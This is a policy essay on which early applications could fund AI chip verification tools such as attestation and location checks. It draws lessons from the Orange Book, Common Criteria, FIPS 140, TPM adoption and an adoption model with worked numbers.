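# Which First Uses Create Demand for AI Verification Tools

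## What AI verification is and why the first buyer matters

AI verification means producing evidence that lets an outsider check a claim about AI hardware, the software on it, or how it is used. A company that rents out AI chips may claim that its chips are in Malaysia, not China. A developer may claim that it ran a particular safety test on a particular model before release. Anyone who has to act on such a claim can take the company's word, send an inspector, or ask for technical evidence that is hard to fake. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* adds the condition that the check must not expose the developer's trade secrets or weaken the system's security.

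Several groups want such evidence. The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, needs to know where chips go after they are sold. Companies that rent computing power want assurance that the provider cannot read their data. Researchers who study international agreements on AI doubt that rival states would hold back unless they could check on each other. The tools these groups want overlap a good deal, but each tool costs money to build and is worth little until somebody accepts its evidence, so somebody has to pay before the rest benefit. The first paying use is the first application whose buyers gain enough to pay for a tool before anyone else has adopted it.

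Older security technologies went through the same stage. Governments rated the security of computers, manufacturers put security chips into PCs, card networks pushed shops and banks towards chip cards, and browser makers pushed websites towards certificates. Only some of these first uses led to others. As of December 2026, the candidates for the first use of AI verification are export controls, chip vendors' conditions of supply, insurance, government purchasing and confidential computing (running code and processing data in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read).

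### What an outsider can check today

The most mature check confirms a chip's identity. Nvidia, the leading designer of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work, offers a service that lets customers confirm that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware, the low-level software that controls the device. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that inspectors use serial numbers as a first screen and then ask a powered-on chip for a cryptographic reply, which is stronger evidence because a cheat may be able to forge the serial number.

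A customer can also check which software a machine loaded when it started. Until recently, this was of limited use for large jobs. As late as April, Ansari (2026) named the lack of support for several GPUs at once as the central limitation in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described newer chips with encrypted links between the GPUs and a check that covers the whole setup. But a multi-GPU machine is still much smaller than the clusters of thousands of chips on which developers train the largest models.

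Inspectors can already verify a chip's location by visiting it, but visits are expensive. Avellar and Grunewald think ping-based location verification will be feasible within about a year. This method bounds a chip's distance from known servers by timing its signed replies.

Checking a workload, meaning what computation the chips performed, is much harder. Software can tell AI training from other work by its power draw and network traffic, and Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95 per cent of the time across ten kinds of model. Those results assume a cooperative cloud provider, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method meant to work without trusted hardware, which gives the GPU puzzles to solve and times its answers. The paper presents the results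 as rough indicators of use, not as proof.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, split the workload problem into two tasks. An inspector must confirm that the chips' declared uses match what they actually do, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. For known data centres, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a design in which the inspector records a hash of all traffic in and out (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) and the operator later shows that the declared work matches that traffic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inference, which means running an already trained model, needs relatively few chips. A check that chips do only permitted work therefore gives high confidence only if inspectors watch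 virtually all the relevant clusters, including any hidden ones.

Properties of the model itself are the hardest to check. With ordinary software, an outsider can rebuild the program from its source and compare hashes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that this fails for AI models because differences in drivers and other underlying software can alter the arithmetic, so an outsider cannot recompute the model and expect the same file. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not how they were made. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also judges interpretability techniques inadequate for determining a model's behaviour from its internals. Two parties can already agree on a test program and run it under confidential computing. The developer supplies a secret model, the tester supplies secret questions, and each learns only the result. The Board doubts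 that the secrecy would hold against everything a state could try.

Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms and finds a similar pattern. Most of what operators can deploy now is monitoring and administrative control, while the methods a treaty would most need are still in research. A first buyer can therefore get only the simpler tools, and it is far from clear how much those help the people who want the harder ones.

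### How attestation works

Many of these checks rely on attestation, in which a device makes a signed statement, backed by a key in its hardware, about its identity and the software it runs. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, names three parties. The attester is the device that produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party, such as a regulator, insurer or customer, uses the result to make a decision. For example, a hospital would be the relying party if it were willing to send patient records to a rented GPU server only if the server runs a known program in a protected mode.

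The process starts in the factory, where the chipmaker places a different secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the secret key, but not to produce one. An attacker who extracts the secret key, or who gets their own key certified in the factory, can forge everything that follows. Birkholz and colleagues therefore treat the factory's handling of keys as part of the system's security.

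When the server starts, a small program in permanent memory computes a hash of the next program, the bootloader, and records it before the bootloader runs. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system. Because each program's hash is recorded before that program can alter the record, a tampered program can be detected by its wrong hash.

The hospital then sends a nonce, an unpredictable single-use number. The chip adds the nonce to its measurements and signs both with its secret key. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could save a good report from last month and send it again after changing the software. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's Hopper chips: software inside a protected virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce and checks that the GPU is a real Hopper chip in confidential mode.

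The verifier then traces the certificate back to the chipmaker and confirms that the chipmaker has not revoked it. It checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with published reference values, which Intel calls "golden measurements".

The hospital decides for itself what to do with the report. In Birkholz and colleagues' scheme, the relying party starts from disbelief and grants access only once the result satisfies its policy. If the report passes, the hospital might release the key that decrypts the records. If the report shows an old firmware version, the hospital might refuse where a less cautious customer would go ahead. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the device, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Attestation supplies evidence for that choice, so it makes a difference only if somebody uses the evidence to make a decision.

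A valid report also leaves much unproven. The nonce proves that the chip signed the report recently, but the measurements may date from when the machine started. They identify the program but don't show whether it is any good. The hospital also depends on Nvidia to design the chip, vouch for its key, supply the reference values and run a verification service. A hospital can probably accept this dependence, but a government that suspects the chipmaker's home state of planting a back door cannot. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips.

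### Why demand does not start by itself

A supplier has to spend much of the money before the first sale. Sometimes the sums are small by the industry's standards. For location checks, Avellar and Grunewald put firmware development at under $1 million and a network of timing servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Changes to the chip itself take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, a built-in count of the calculations a chip performs, and that it would take four more years to get enough of the chips into use. For hardware that rival states could rely on, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars and two years to impossible. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, conclude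 from the long lead times that research cannot wait until a policy calls for it. That may be right, but someone must then fund tools that have no likely buyer yet.

A chipmaker has little reason to build and maintain a verification feature that no regulator, insurer or customer asks for, and a regulator or insurer can hardly demand evidence that most chips cannot produce, so each side waits for the other. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, describe the same problem with DNSSEC, a standard for adding signatures to the directory that turns website names into network addresses. The companies that sell names would support the signatures once customers asked for them. But customers gained little from signing until users' software checked signatures, and few users understood enough to ask for software that did.

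Tools for proving authenticity have an extra handicap, which Ozment and Schechter illustrate with email. Bob receives an unsigned message with Alice's name on it. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be hers if she has never adopted signatures. If Bob doesn't know whether she signs, he must either accept unsigned mail, which defeats the purpose of signatures, or reject it and lose the mail of everyone who hasn't adopted them. A regulator faces the same difficulty with a chip that sends no attestation. A smuggler may have it, or it may be an older model in a legal data centre. While adoption is low, a regulator who treats a missing attestation as proof of smuggling will mostly punish legal owners.

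Much of the benefit of AI verification goes to people who do not pay for it. If chips report their location, the public of the exporting country gains security, while the chipmaker pays for the engineering and the chip's owner puts up with the intrusion. Ozment and Schechter note that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, but that the gains are often spread among too many people for this to happen. Chipmakers do have some reasons of their own to support location reporting. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chipmaker could keep selling to more countries if regulators knew where its chips were, and could catch customers who break the terms of service by filling data centres with cheaper gaming chips. But wider sales depend on a government relaxing its rules in return, and O'Gara and colleagues concede that officials might want extremely high confidence first.

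### Critical mass in numbers

In Ozment and Schechter's model, each user weighs the cost of adopting a technology against a benefit that never falls as more users adopt it. Adoption spreads unaided only if the users can be put in an order where each one's benefit exceeds their cost, given that everyone earlier in the order has adopted. Adoption is worthwhile for society whenever the adopters' total benefits exceed their total costs, so a technology can be worthwhile for society and still never start to spread.

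Suppose, for example, that adopting a tool costs each buyer 10 and brings a benefit of *v* + 0.1*n*, where *v* is what the tool is worth to the buyer if nobody else has adopted it and *n* is the number of buyers who already have. A buyer adopts when the benefit is at least 10. Of a hundred buyers, ten have *v* = 12, thirty have *v* = 9 and sixty have *v* = 6. The ten adopt at once, since 12 exceeds 10. Each of the thirty then gets 9 + 1 = 10, so they adopt too. With forty buyers in, each of the sixty gets 6 + 4 = 10, so all hundred end up adopting.

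Now suppose that only five buyers have *v* = 12. Once they join, the thirty would get 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, which is less than the cost of 10, so they stay out and adoption stops at five. No buyer has made a mistake, but all of them are worse off than if all 95 had joined. In that case, even a buyer with *v* = 6 would get 6 + 9.4 = 15.4.

If there are still ten first buyers but the 0.1 falls to 0.05, as it might for a tool that suits its first buyers but serves later ones less well, the thirty again get only 9.5 and adoption stops at ten.

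Critical mass is the number of adopters at which joining becomes worthwhile for the next group without further help. Each group has its own critical mass, which depends on how much each earlier adopter adds to the value of joining.

| Group | Own benefit *v* | Critical mass at 0.1 per adopter | Critical mass at 0.05 per adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Next thirty | 9 | 10 | 20 |
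| Last sixty | 6 | 40 | 80 |

At 0.05, the last sixty need eighty buyers ahead of them, but there are only forty. Even if a government paid the thirty to join, the sixty would still stay out. The straight line is a simplification, because Ozment and Schechter's curves have diminishing returns, so the earliest adopters add the most.

### Six ways to start adoption

The bluntest of the six approaches that Ozment and Schechter set out is a global mandate, under which everyone must adopt the technology or face a penalty. They ruled it out for DNSSEC because the US government has no power to impose the standard abroad. A mandate may work better for AI chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. A rule that bound a handful of firms could therefore reach most new chips, though it would not require anyone to use the verification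 evidence.

A partial mandate compels just enough users to reach critical mass, for instance government agencies and their suppliers. Which users it compels matters a good deal. In the case that stalled at five, a rule that compels five of the sixty least interested buyers brings the count to ten. The thirty then join, bringing it to forty, and the other fifty-five follow. If the rule instead compels five of the thirty, adoption stops at thirty-five, because those five would have joined anyway once the count reached ten. The numbers are contrived, but the easiest people to compel are often those who were nearly persuaded already. Partial mandates can also fail to spread beyond the users they compel. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted and authenticated form of web traffic, and in 2006 Ozment and Schechter found that most other sites had not followed.

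Bundling attaches the tool to something early adopters want for its own sake. A firm that buys confidential computing to keep its data secret also gets attestation, whether or not it wants to prove anything to a regulator.

Some tools are useful even when only one organisation adopts them, and Ozment and Schechter call their spread subnetwork adoption. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. SSH, a program for controlling a distant computer securely, spread in much the same way. Administrators already feared password theft, the new command worked like the old one, and an organisation got nearly the full benefit as soon as its own machines had switched. IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating any internet traffic, was also adopted inside organisations, for the private networks through which staff connect to the office from outside, but it did not spread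 further. Each employee's software held the keys for a single server and didn't help them communicate securely with anyone else, which is the 0.05 case or worse.

Organisations can also agree to adopt together, which Ozment and Schechter call coordination, but somebody must find the partners, draft the terms and hold everyone to them. A subsidy lowers the cost of adopting. The US Department of Homeland Security, for example, helped to pay for free DNSSEC software. In the case with five first buyers, cutting the cost from 10 to 9.5 is enough to bring in the thirty and then the sixty. With ten first buyers and 0.05 per adopter, the same cut brings in the thirty, but adoption stops again at forty.

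Ozment and Schechter expected that partial mandates, bundling and subsidies would together secure wide adoption of DNSSEC, though they would not say how fast. By 2014, only a few per cent of the most visited websites used it. Their paper offers a good list of ways to encourage adoption, but a method's inclusion is weak evidence that it will work.

### Four questions for every case

That requires looking at what happened to particular tools, and four questions make the cases comparable. The first is who paid. In the example, this depends on how many buyers have a *v* above 10, which is easy to overestimate when a tool has enthusiastic sponsors. The second is who could compel others to buy. A regulator, a card network or a supplier with no serious rival can bring in buyers whose own benefit is too small to persuade them. The third is whether anyone used the evidence. Relying parties who act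 on the reports draw in the next buyer, but a chip that can attest may never receive a challenge, so a count of installed chips can badly overstate *n*. The fourth is whether the tool served later uses or only the first one, which in the example is the difference between 0.1 and 0.05.

IPsec shows why all four are needed. Organisations paid for IPsec private networks to connect remote staff securely. They could require their employees to use them, and the office server used the keys to decide whom to let in. IPsec succeeded by those standards. But keys that gave access to one company's server didn't help anyone authenticate a stranger, so the use that organisations paid for did little to spread IPsec.

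## Government security ratings for computers and cryptography

The US Department of Defense was an early buyer of evidence about computer security. It had kept older machines in locked vaults, but that stopped working when computers began to serve many users at once. By 1970 the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which flew mostly unclassified cargo and passengers, wanted to handle its occasional secret missions on a mainframe that people without security clearance also used. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that in 1972 an expert panel estimated that lacking such systems cost $100 million a year. The department therefore expected a large benefit, and it could set the terms on which its agencies bought computers.

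The department first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to rate products that commercial vendors developed for the general market. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, housed a new centre for this work. In August 1983 the centre published its criteria, soon known as the Orange Book. Teams from the government and federally funded research centres examined each product and gave it a class.

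### The Orange Book's classes

The classes ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. In C1 and C2, a file's owner decided who could read it. From B1 upwards, the system had to enforce labels such as Secret and Top Secret. A program handling Top Secret data, for example, could not write to a file that a user with a lower clearance could read, even if the file's owner wanted to allow it. The higher classes added protections and, above all, stronger grounds for believing that the protections worked.

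Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some of them repeats for new versions of the same product.

| Class | Main addition to the class below | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | File owners control access | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, a record of security events, no data left over from other users | 32 |
| B1 | Labels that users cannot override | 28 |
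| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | A computer-assisted proof that the specification fits the model | 4 |

The centre had expected vendors to enter at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then do the real work at B2 and above. Staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They assumed commercial customers would come to want labels too, but a bank has no Top Secret clearances, and it worries more about unauthorised changes to its records than about leaks. Labels were a problem even for the military. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a label-based system for military messages and found it almost unusable.

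Evaluation was also slower and less predictable than vendors had expected. An early draft of the criteria had listed RACF, IBM's access control product for mainframes, as an example of C2, but in 1984 it received only C1, apparently because IBM thought that clearing old data from reused storage would slow the machine too much. Evaluators then began to demand detailed design documents even for C2 and B1, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own developers did not use. A 1988 entry in an online forum shared by vendors and evaluators defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

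With so few products on its list, the centre settled for a lower goal and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". The rule behind it was the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), issued by NTISSC, a committee that set security policy for federal computer systems. It gave agencies and their contractors five years to bring systems up to C2 wherever users had different rights to classified or sensitive information. But an agency could exempt itself if the change would be too costly, technically unsound or disruptive, as long as its own approving official put the reasons and the alternatives in writing. The policy required C2 protection but did not mention any requirement for products to pass an evaluation.

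The number of evaluations still rose, from 2.5 a year in 1984–87 to 4 in 1988–92 and nearly 8 in 1993–98. It peaked in 1994, two years after the deadline. Lipner thinks the policy worked by default, because most vendors put their standard operating system through a C2 evaluation and agencies could hardly buy one that had not passed. He leaves open whether vendors would have added the same features anyway. Many probably would have, since any organisation whose staff share a computer has some use for logins and audit records.

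Ordinary products had already nearly reached class C2. The policy therefore resembles a partial mandate that compels those who were almost persuaded to comply anyway, and it did little for the higher classes. After the change of emphasis, no vendor started a new product aimed at B2 or higher.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, had tried to build a product for the top of the scale. It conceived the project in 1981 for its VAX line of minicomputers. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) describes the product as a virtual machine monitor, which is software that makes one computer behave like several, each with its own operating system. With such software, an agency could keep Secret and Top Secret work apart on the same hardware.

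The separation depended on a security kernel, the core of the software through which every request for data had to pass. A kernel is supposed to be small enough for people to analyse completely. Digital's kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, and its mathematical specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines if the team had finished it. A feasibility study in 1982 was favourable and a prototype was running by 1984, but full trials at customers' sites began only in late 1989. The trials went well, and the developers were confident that they could get an A1 rating.

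By then, the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer models. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained. Many organisations had also replaced shared minicomputers with individual workstations. Digital had plans to deal with these problems, but it did not expect sales to cover the cost of the work, and it cancelled the project in 1990.

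Export rules made the market smaller still. The State Department controlled exports of operating systems rated B3 or A1 so strictly that Digital expected to lose sales even among close NATO allies. Another part of the government was encouraging industry to build these systems at the same time.

Lipner attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. His account is not neutral, since he made the decision as manager and some others on the project thought there were enough potential users. But Honeywell's experience supports it. Its SCOMP system, the first to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 per cent to the market it could reach with B3. The strict export rules applied to both classes, so they cannot explain the small difference. Customers seem to have placed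 little value on the extra proof.

Agencies issued requests for proposals that implied strong security, then waived or weakened the requirement because the highly rated products were expensive and out of date. Lost sales raised the cost of each unit, which gave the next agency a reason to ask for a waiver. An A1 product had better prospects when it had a customer from the start. Blacker, a set of devices for securing the military's data network, earned the A1 rating in 1991 after seven years of work, five of them under evaluation. It met one network's need but did not create a market for other A1 products.

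### Common Criteria and who pays the laboratory

The NSA's centre evaluated only US vendors' products. Other countries set up their own schemes, so a company that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pass two evaluations. The Common Criteria, an international standard that replaced the American and European criteria in 1999, removed this duplication. Each country in its recognition arrangement accepts results from any laboratory accredited under the scheme. By about 2014, by Lipner's count, 17 countries carried out evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

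The new scheme also separated what a product does from how thoroughly a laboratory has checked it. The vendor lists the functions it wants evaluated in a security target, which may follow a profile written by users. The laboratory then evaluates those functions at one of seven assurance levels. A certificate at a high level can cover only a few functions, so a buyer has to read the security target to find out which ones.

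The United States made these certificates a condition of purchase through a January 2000 policy called NSTISSP 11. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the terms. From July 2002, any commercial security product that an agency bought for a national security system had to have passed an approved evaluation. This rule was more practical than the 1987 policy because it applied to a specific purchase and named the acceptable evaluations. But it exempted products that agencies already owned, and it let agencies defer compliance case by case if the evaluated products did not cover their needs or lacked current technology. Evaluation was optional for systems outside national security.

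The vendor chose one of ten accredited US laboratories and negotiated the price with it. Vendors complained that evaluation was too expensive. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade magazine GCN (2007) that the scheme would be all right if it cost $10,000 and took a few weeks, but not if it cost millions of dollars. Paller was criticising the scheme, so his figures are a poor guide to the typical price. Delay was perhaps a more serious problem than price. The US scheme was meant to evaluate finished products, and by the time a certificate arrived, an agency often had to choose between an approved version that was obsolete and a current version that nobody had evaluated.

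Letting the vendor choose and pay the laboratory gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told GCN that vendors were already switching evaluators when one refused them what they wanted. Mutual recognition makes this worse, because every member country accepts a certificate from the most lenient laboratory. In the US, a government body reviewed each American laboratory's results before it issued a certificate. But the US also accepted foreign certificates under the recognition arrangement, and customers could not repeat the tests because vendors kept their source code secret. Shapiro proposed publishing the whole trail of evidence, which few sellers of proprietary software would accept.

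Attestation avoids part of this problem because relying parties can check the reports themselves. But a chipmaker could still shop around for a lenient review of its design and factory.

It is unclear whether the certificates made systems safer. Vendors, laboratories and agencies told GAO that evaluations had uncovered flaws, which vendors then fixed, but nobody had measured the overall effect. At the levels where most products were evaluated, the laboratory examined documents and the development process, not the software. "We're just going through the motions," Symantec's head of product certification told GCN. Agencies needed the certificate to buy a product, but they could learn little from it about how well the product would resist attack. When independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than the rest, according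 to Lipner.

Lipner later worked for Microsoft, and vendors had their own reasons to dislike the process. But the scheme's members eventually reached much the same view and moved from detailed examination of a product's design to narrow lists of features with set tests. In 2014 the US scheme stated that broad evaluation of operating systems, which the Orange Book had set out to do, did not improve security enough to justify its cost.

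### FIPS 140 and the smaller claim

FIPS 140 started with a narrow scope. It covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues Federal Information Processing Standards for federal agencies, published the first version in 1994 and set up a validation programme with the Canadian government the following year. A laboratory tests the module with inputs whose correct outputs it knows, and checks how the module stores keys, who can operate it and what happens when a self-test fails. The standard has four levels, which differ largely in how well the module resists physical tampering.

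If a federal agency uses cryptography to protect sensitive information, the module needs a FIPS 140 certificate, and NIST treats data from an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Agency heads could at first waive the standard, but the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 ended that. NSTISSP 11 accepted FIPS 140 validation as one of its three routes, so the same certificate could also help to sell a product for national security systems. Later programmes for cloud services (FedRAMP) and defence contractors (CMMC) also built on FIPS 140 validation.

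NIST has issued several thousand FIPS 140 certificates, compared with 76 evaluations under the Orange Book. This comparison overstates FIPS 140's lead, because a cryptographic module is much smaller than an operating system and some certificates cover the same module under another company's name. Still, the makers of ordinary operating systems, phones and network equipment now routinely have their modules validated, and commercial customers receive those modules whether or not they asked for them.

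Vendors seek validation even though the process is slow. NIST approved FIPS 140-3 in 2019 to align the standard with an international one, and during the changeover some vendors waited more than a year for a certificate. NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the previous version to move to a historical list in September 2026, which pushes vendors to validate again if they want to sell for new federal systems. As with Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Neither long queues nor the laboratory's incentives, then, can be enough to make a scheme fail.

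### Why one rating lasted

The firmness of the rule probably explains why vendors keep renewing FIPS 140 certificates. Agencies could excuse themselves from C2 and defer compliance with NSTISSP 11, but since 2002 they have had no waiver from FIPS 140. Without that rule, vendors would still encrypt data, but they would have much less reason to pay for the paperwork. Firmness explains less well how demand began, because C2 spread under a rule with easy exceptions, and the FIPS 140 programme had been running for seven years when Congress ended the waivers. The high Orange Book ratings are not a fair test of the explanation, because NTISSC never set a general requirement above C2. A firm rule for B2 might have created a market, or it might have left agencies with almost nothing to buy.

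Narrow scope explains more, because a laboratory can settle whether an encryption routine gives the right output. Whether an operating system could ever leak a secret is much harder to settle, and the Orange Book's evaluators and vendors argued for years about which parts of a system the criteria covered. The Common Criteria's members also turned to narrow tests after broad ones had disappointed them. But a narrow claim does not create demand by itself. SCOMP's kernel was fairly small, with only about 10,000 lines of code to examine, but hardly anyone bought the product. Narrow scope also limits what the buyer learns, since a validated module can be part of a badly insecure product.

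The two schemes differ more in how much a result can be reused. A vendor can validate one cryptographic module and build it into dozens of products, and other companies can build on it too, as many have with the free OpenSSL library. An Orange Book rating, by contrast, applied to one version of a product in one configuration. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were explicitly for standalone computers, just as organisations were starting to connect theirs. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT still held only for machines with no network connection and a disabled floppy drive, which is not how most people used Windows.

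Reuse by other kinds of customer probably mattered most. Banks, hospitals and shops need encryption whether or not a government is buying, and a module that suits an agency will usually suit them. Few organisations outside defence and intelligence have a use for Top Secret labels. C2 is an intermediate case, since its logins and access controls are now standard in ordinary operating systems but the rating itself no longer exists. Three schemes, all with the US government as a leading buyer, are weak evidence for a general rule. But they suggest that a government's purchases can make a certificate routine when other customers already want what it certifies, and that even a rich first buyer struggles to do so when they don't.

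## Security chips in personal computers

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip that stores keys and records which software a computer loaded when it started. Companies developed it without a government commission. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance in January 1999 to develop a common standard and invited other companies to join that October, according to the *Study on the Impact of Trusted Computing on Identity and Identity Management* by the European research network FIDIS. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took over the standard in 2003. Tech Monitor reported that only IBM had brought products to market by then.

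IBM at first charged $50 for a security chip that cost it about half that to install. In TechNewsWorld's *Computers with Security Chips Poised for Takeoff*, an analyst at the research firm IDC explained the slow sales: "It costs something, so people want to know what they need it for." By 2005, IBM's cost had fallen to about a dollar, and the company no longer charged for the chip. This removed the main obstacle to shipping it, but also the need to find buyers who wanted it.

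The TPM keeps its record in 24 registers, which software cannot write to directly. Instead, software sends the chip a measurement *m*, and the chip replaces the register's old value with *h*(old value, *m*), where *h* is a hash function. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order, so a malicious program cannot erase the record that it was loaded. A verifier cannot tell from the value alone which programs produced it, so it also needs a log of the measurements, which the computer keeps in ordinary storage.

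An owner can use the registers locally by setting the chip to release a key only while the registers hold particular values, which is called sealing. The chip can also sign the register values for an outsider. This is called remote attestation, and it is the function closest to AI verification. Although remote attestation caused almost all the early controversy, the eventual demand was almost all for sealing and other local uses.

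### Fears of lost control

Intel had already angered the public by putting a serial number in its Pentium III processors. Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, suggested that the reaction led Intel to set up the alliance and "seek safety in numbers". The alliance did little to reassure its critics. The Register's *Intel, MS, other names face fresh privacy row* (2000) reported that the alliance's 70 or so members had to sign non-disclosure agreements to learn more about the plans.

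Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, expected attestation to serve software vendors and film studios against the owner's interests. Disney could send a film only to a PC that proved it was running an approved player. Microsoft could lock documents so that only its own programs opened them. A law firm with such files from a thousand clients would then need each client's permission to switch to a rival product. An owner could always turn the chip off, but Anderson thought the consequences might be intolerable by 2008.

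Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, made a narrower objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Schoen welcomed sealing and objected only to the way attestation treated the owner as a possible attacker. Microsoft's MSN website had once briefly blocked rival browsers, and users got around the block by making their browsers impersonate Microsoft's. Attestation would prevent this, so any website with enough market power could dictate which software its visitors used.

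Schoen's remedy was an "owner override", which would let only the owner make the computer issue an inaccurate report. Schoen acknowledged in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies resisted the idea. Owners could still find out whether a virus had altered their machines, and they would keep nearly everything else they want from attestation. But the report would be worthless to anyone who distrusts the owner. A regulator checking a chip buyer's claims is in that position, so AI verification cannot adopt Schoen's compromise.

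The abuses Anderson described did not become routine, mainly because hardly anyone used remote attestation. But the row did affect how manufacturers shipped the chip. In December 2005 the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) recommended that the chip be opt-in, and several major manufacturers delivered their PCs with the TPM switched off. The NSA criticised the result in a white paper published by the TCG, *The Case for Turning on Trusted Platform Modules*. Settings differed between manufacturers, and even between one manufacturer's products, so application developers could not count on a working chip and had little reason to write software for it.

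### Hundreds of millions of unused chips

Even so, shipments grew quickly. IDC estimated that 8 million computers with TPMs shipped in 2004 and expected 20 million in 2005. eWeek, a trade magazine, reported an IDC forecast of more than 250 million a year by 2010.

The total number of TPMs passed 300 million in about 2010, but no more than 1 to 2 per cent of them (3 to 6 million) were in use, according to Dark Reading's *Trusted Computing Group's hardware authentication technology pervasive, but rarely 'switched on'*. The estimate came from Steven Sprague, the head of Wave Systems, who called it the industry consensus. Nobody had a way to count the chips in use, and Sprague sold software for managing TPMs, so he had some interest in describing a large untapped market. He also said that nine times out of ten he had to tell a customer's executives that they already owned the chips.

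Wilson (2011), in *Technology now built into more than 500 million PCs*, described a conference that September whose chief sponsor was the NSA. A speaker asked everyone who thought the technology was ready to deploy to stand up, and nobody did. It had a few large users by then, including the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers with 85,000 machines and the chemical company BASF with about 80,000. Shipment totals from these years differ. The NSA's white paper gives more than 400 million over eight years, while the Trusted Computing Group puts the total for 2010 near a billion. On either figure, the two companies together accounted for less than 0.05 per cent of shipments.

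### Disk encryption and the purchasing rules

BitLocker, the disk encryption that Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, gave owners a practical reason to use the chip. The TPM seals the disk's key so that only that chip can release it, and only when its registers hold the same values as when BitLocker was turned on. Someone who steals a laptop therefore can't get the key by moving the disk to another computer, which lacks the chip, or by starting the laptop from a memory stick, which loads different software and so changes the register values. The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) warns that if the TPM is a separate chip, an attacker with a probe may be able to read the key on its way to the processor, and recommends requiring a PIN as well.

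BitLocker protects a laptop even if no other computer has a TPM. In the earlier example's terms, all of its value is in *v*, the benefit to a buyer when nobody else has adopted, so it needs no critical mass. It still spread slowly at first. A Microsoft manager recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Solving the TPM Uptake Challenge* that Windows 7 users had to enable the TPM, restart, and then accept changes to an unfamiliar component on a screen that appeared before Windows loaded. BitLocker could also run without a TPM, so not all of its users needed one.

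Lost laptops also prompted the best-known government requirement. On 3 July 2007, the Department of Defense's chief information officer issued a memo, *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices*, ordering the department's components to encrypt all non-public data on portable devices. They also had to buy only computers with a TPM, where one was available, or justify the exception in writing. The TPM requirement covered servers and desktops as well as laptops.

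Officials explained in the Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2008) that the department wanted the chip because many future software products would use it. BitLocker did not yet qualify because it lacked the FIPS 140-2 validation that the department required for all its encryption. A few weeks before the memo, the government had awarded contracts that could exceed $79 million for other companies' encryption products. Agencies needed and paid for encryption, and the TPM was an addition that they might use later.

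The officials also noted that the TPM was already standard on most new computers, so the rule can't have done much to start production. It probably gave manufacturers a reason to keep the chip in the computers they sold to businesses, but it did much less to get the chip used. In 2024 the NSA answered a hypothetical question from an organisation that had bought TPMs without using them and wanted to know if that was enough. The NSA replied that the department required only the purchase. Separate configuration rules, however, did require many machines to protect login credentials with the chip.

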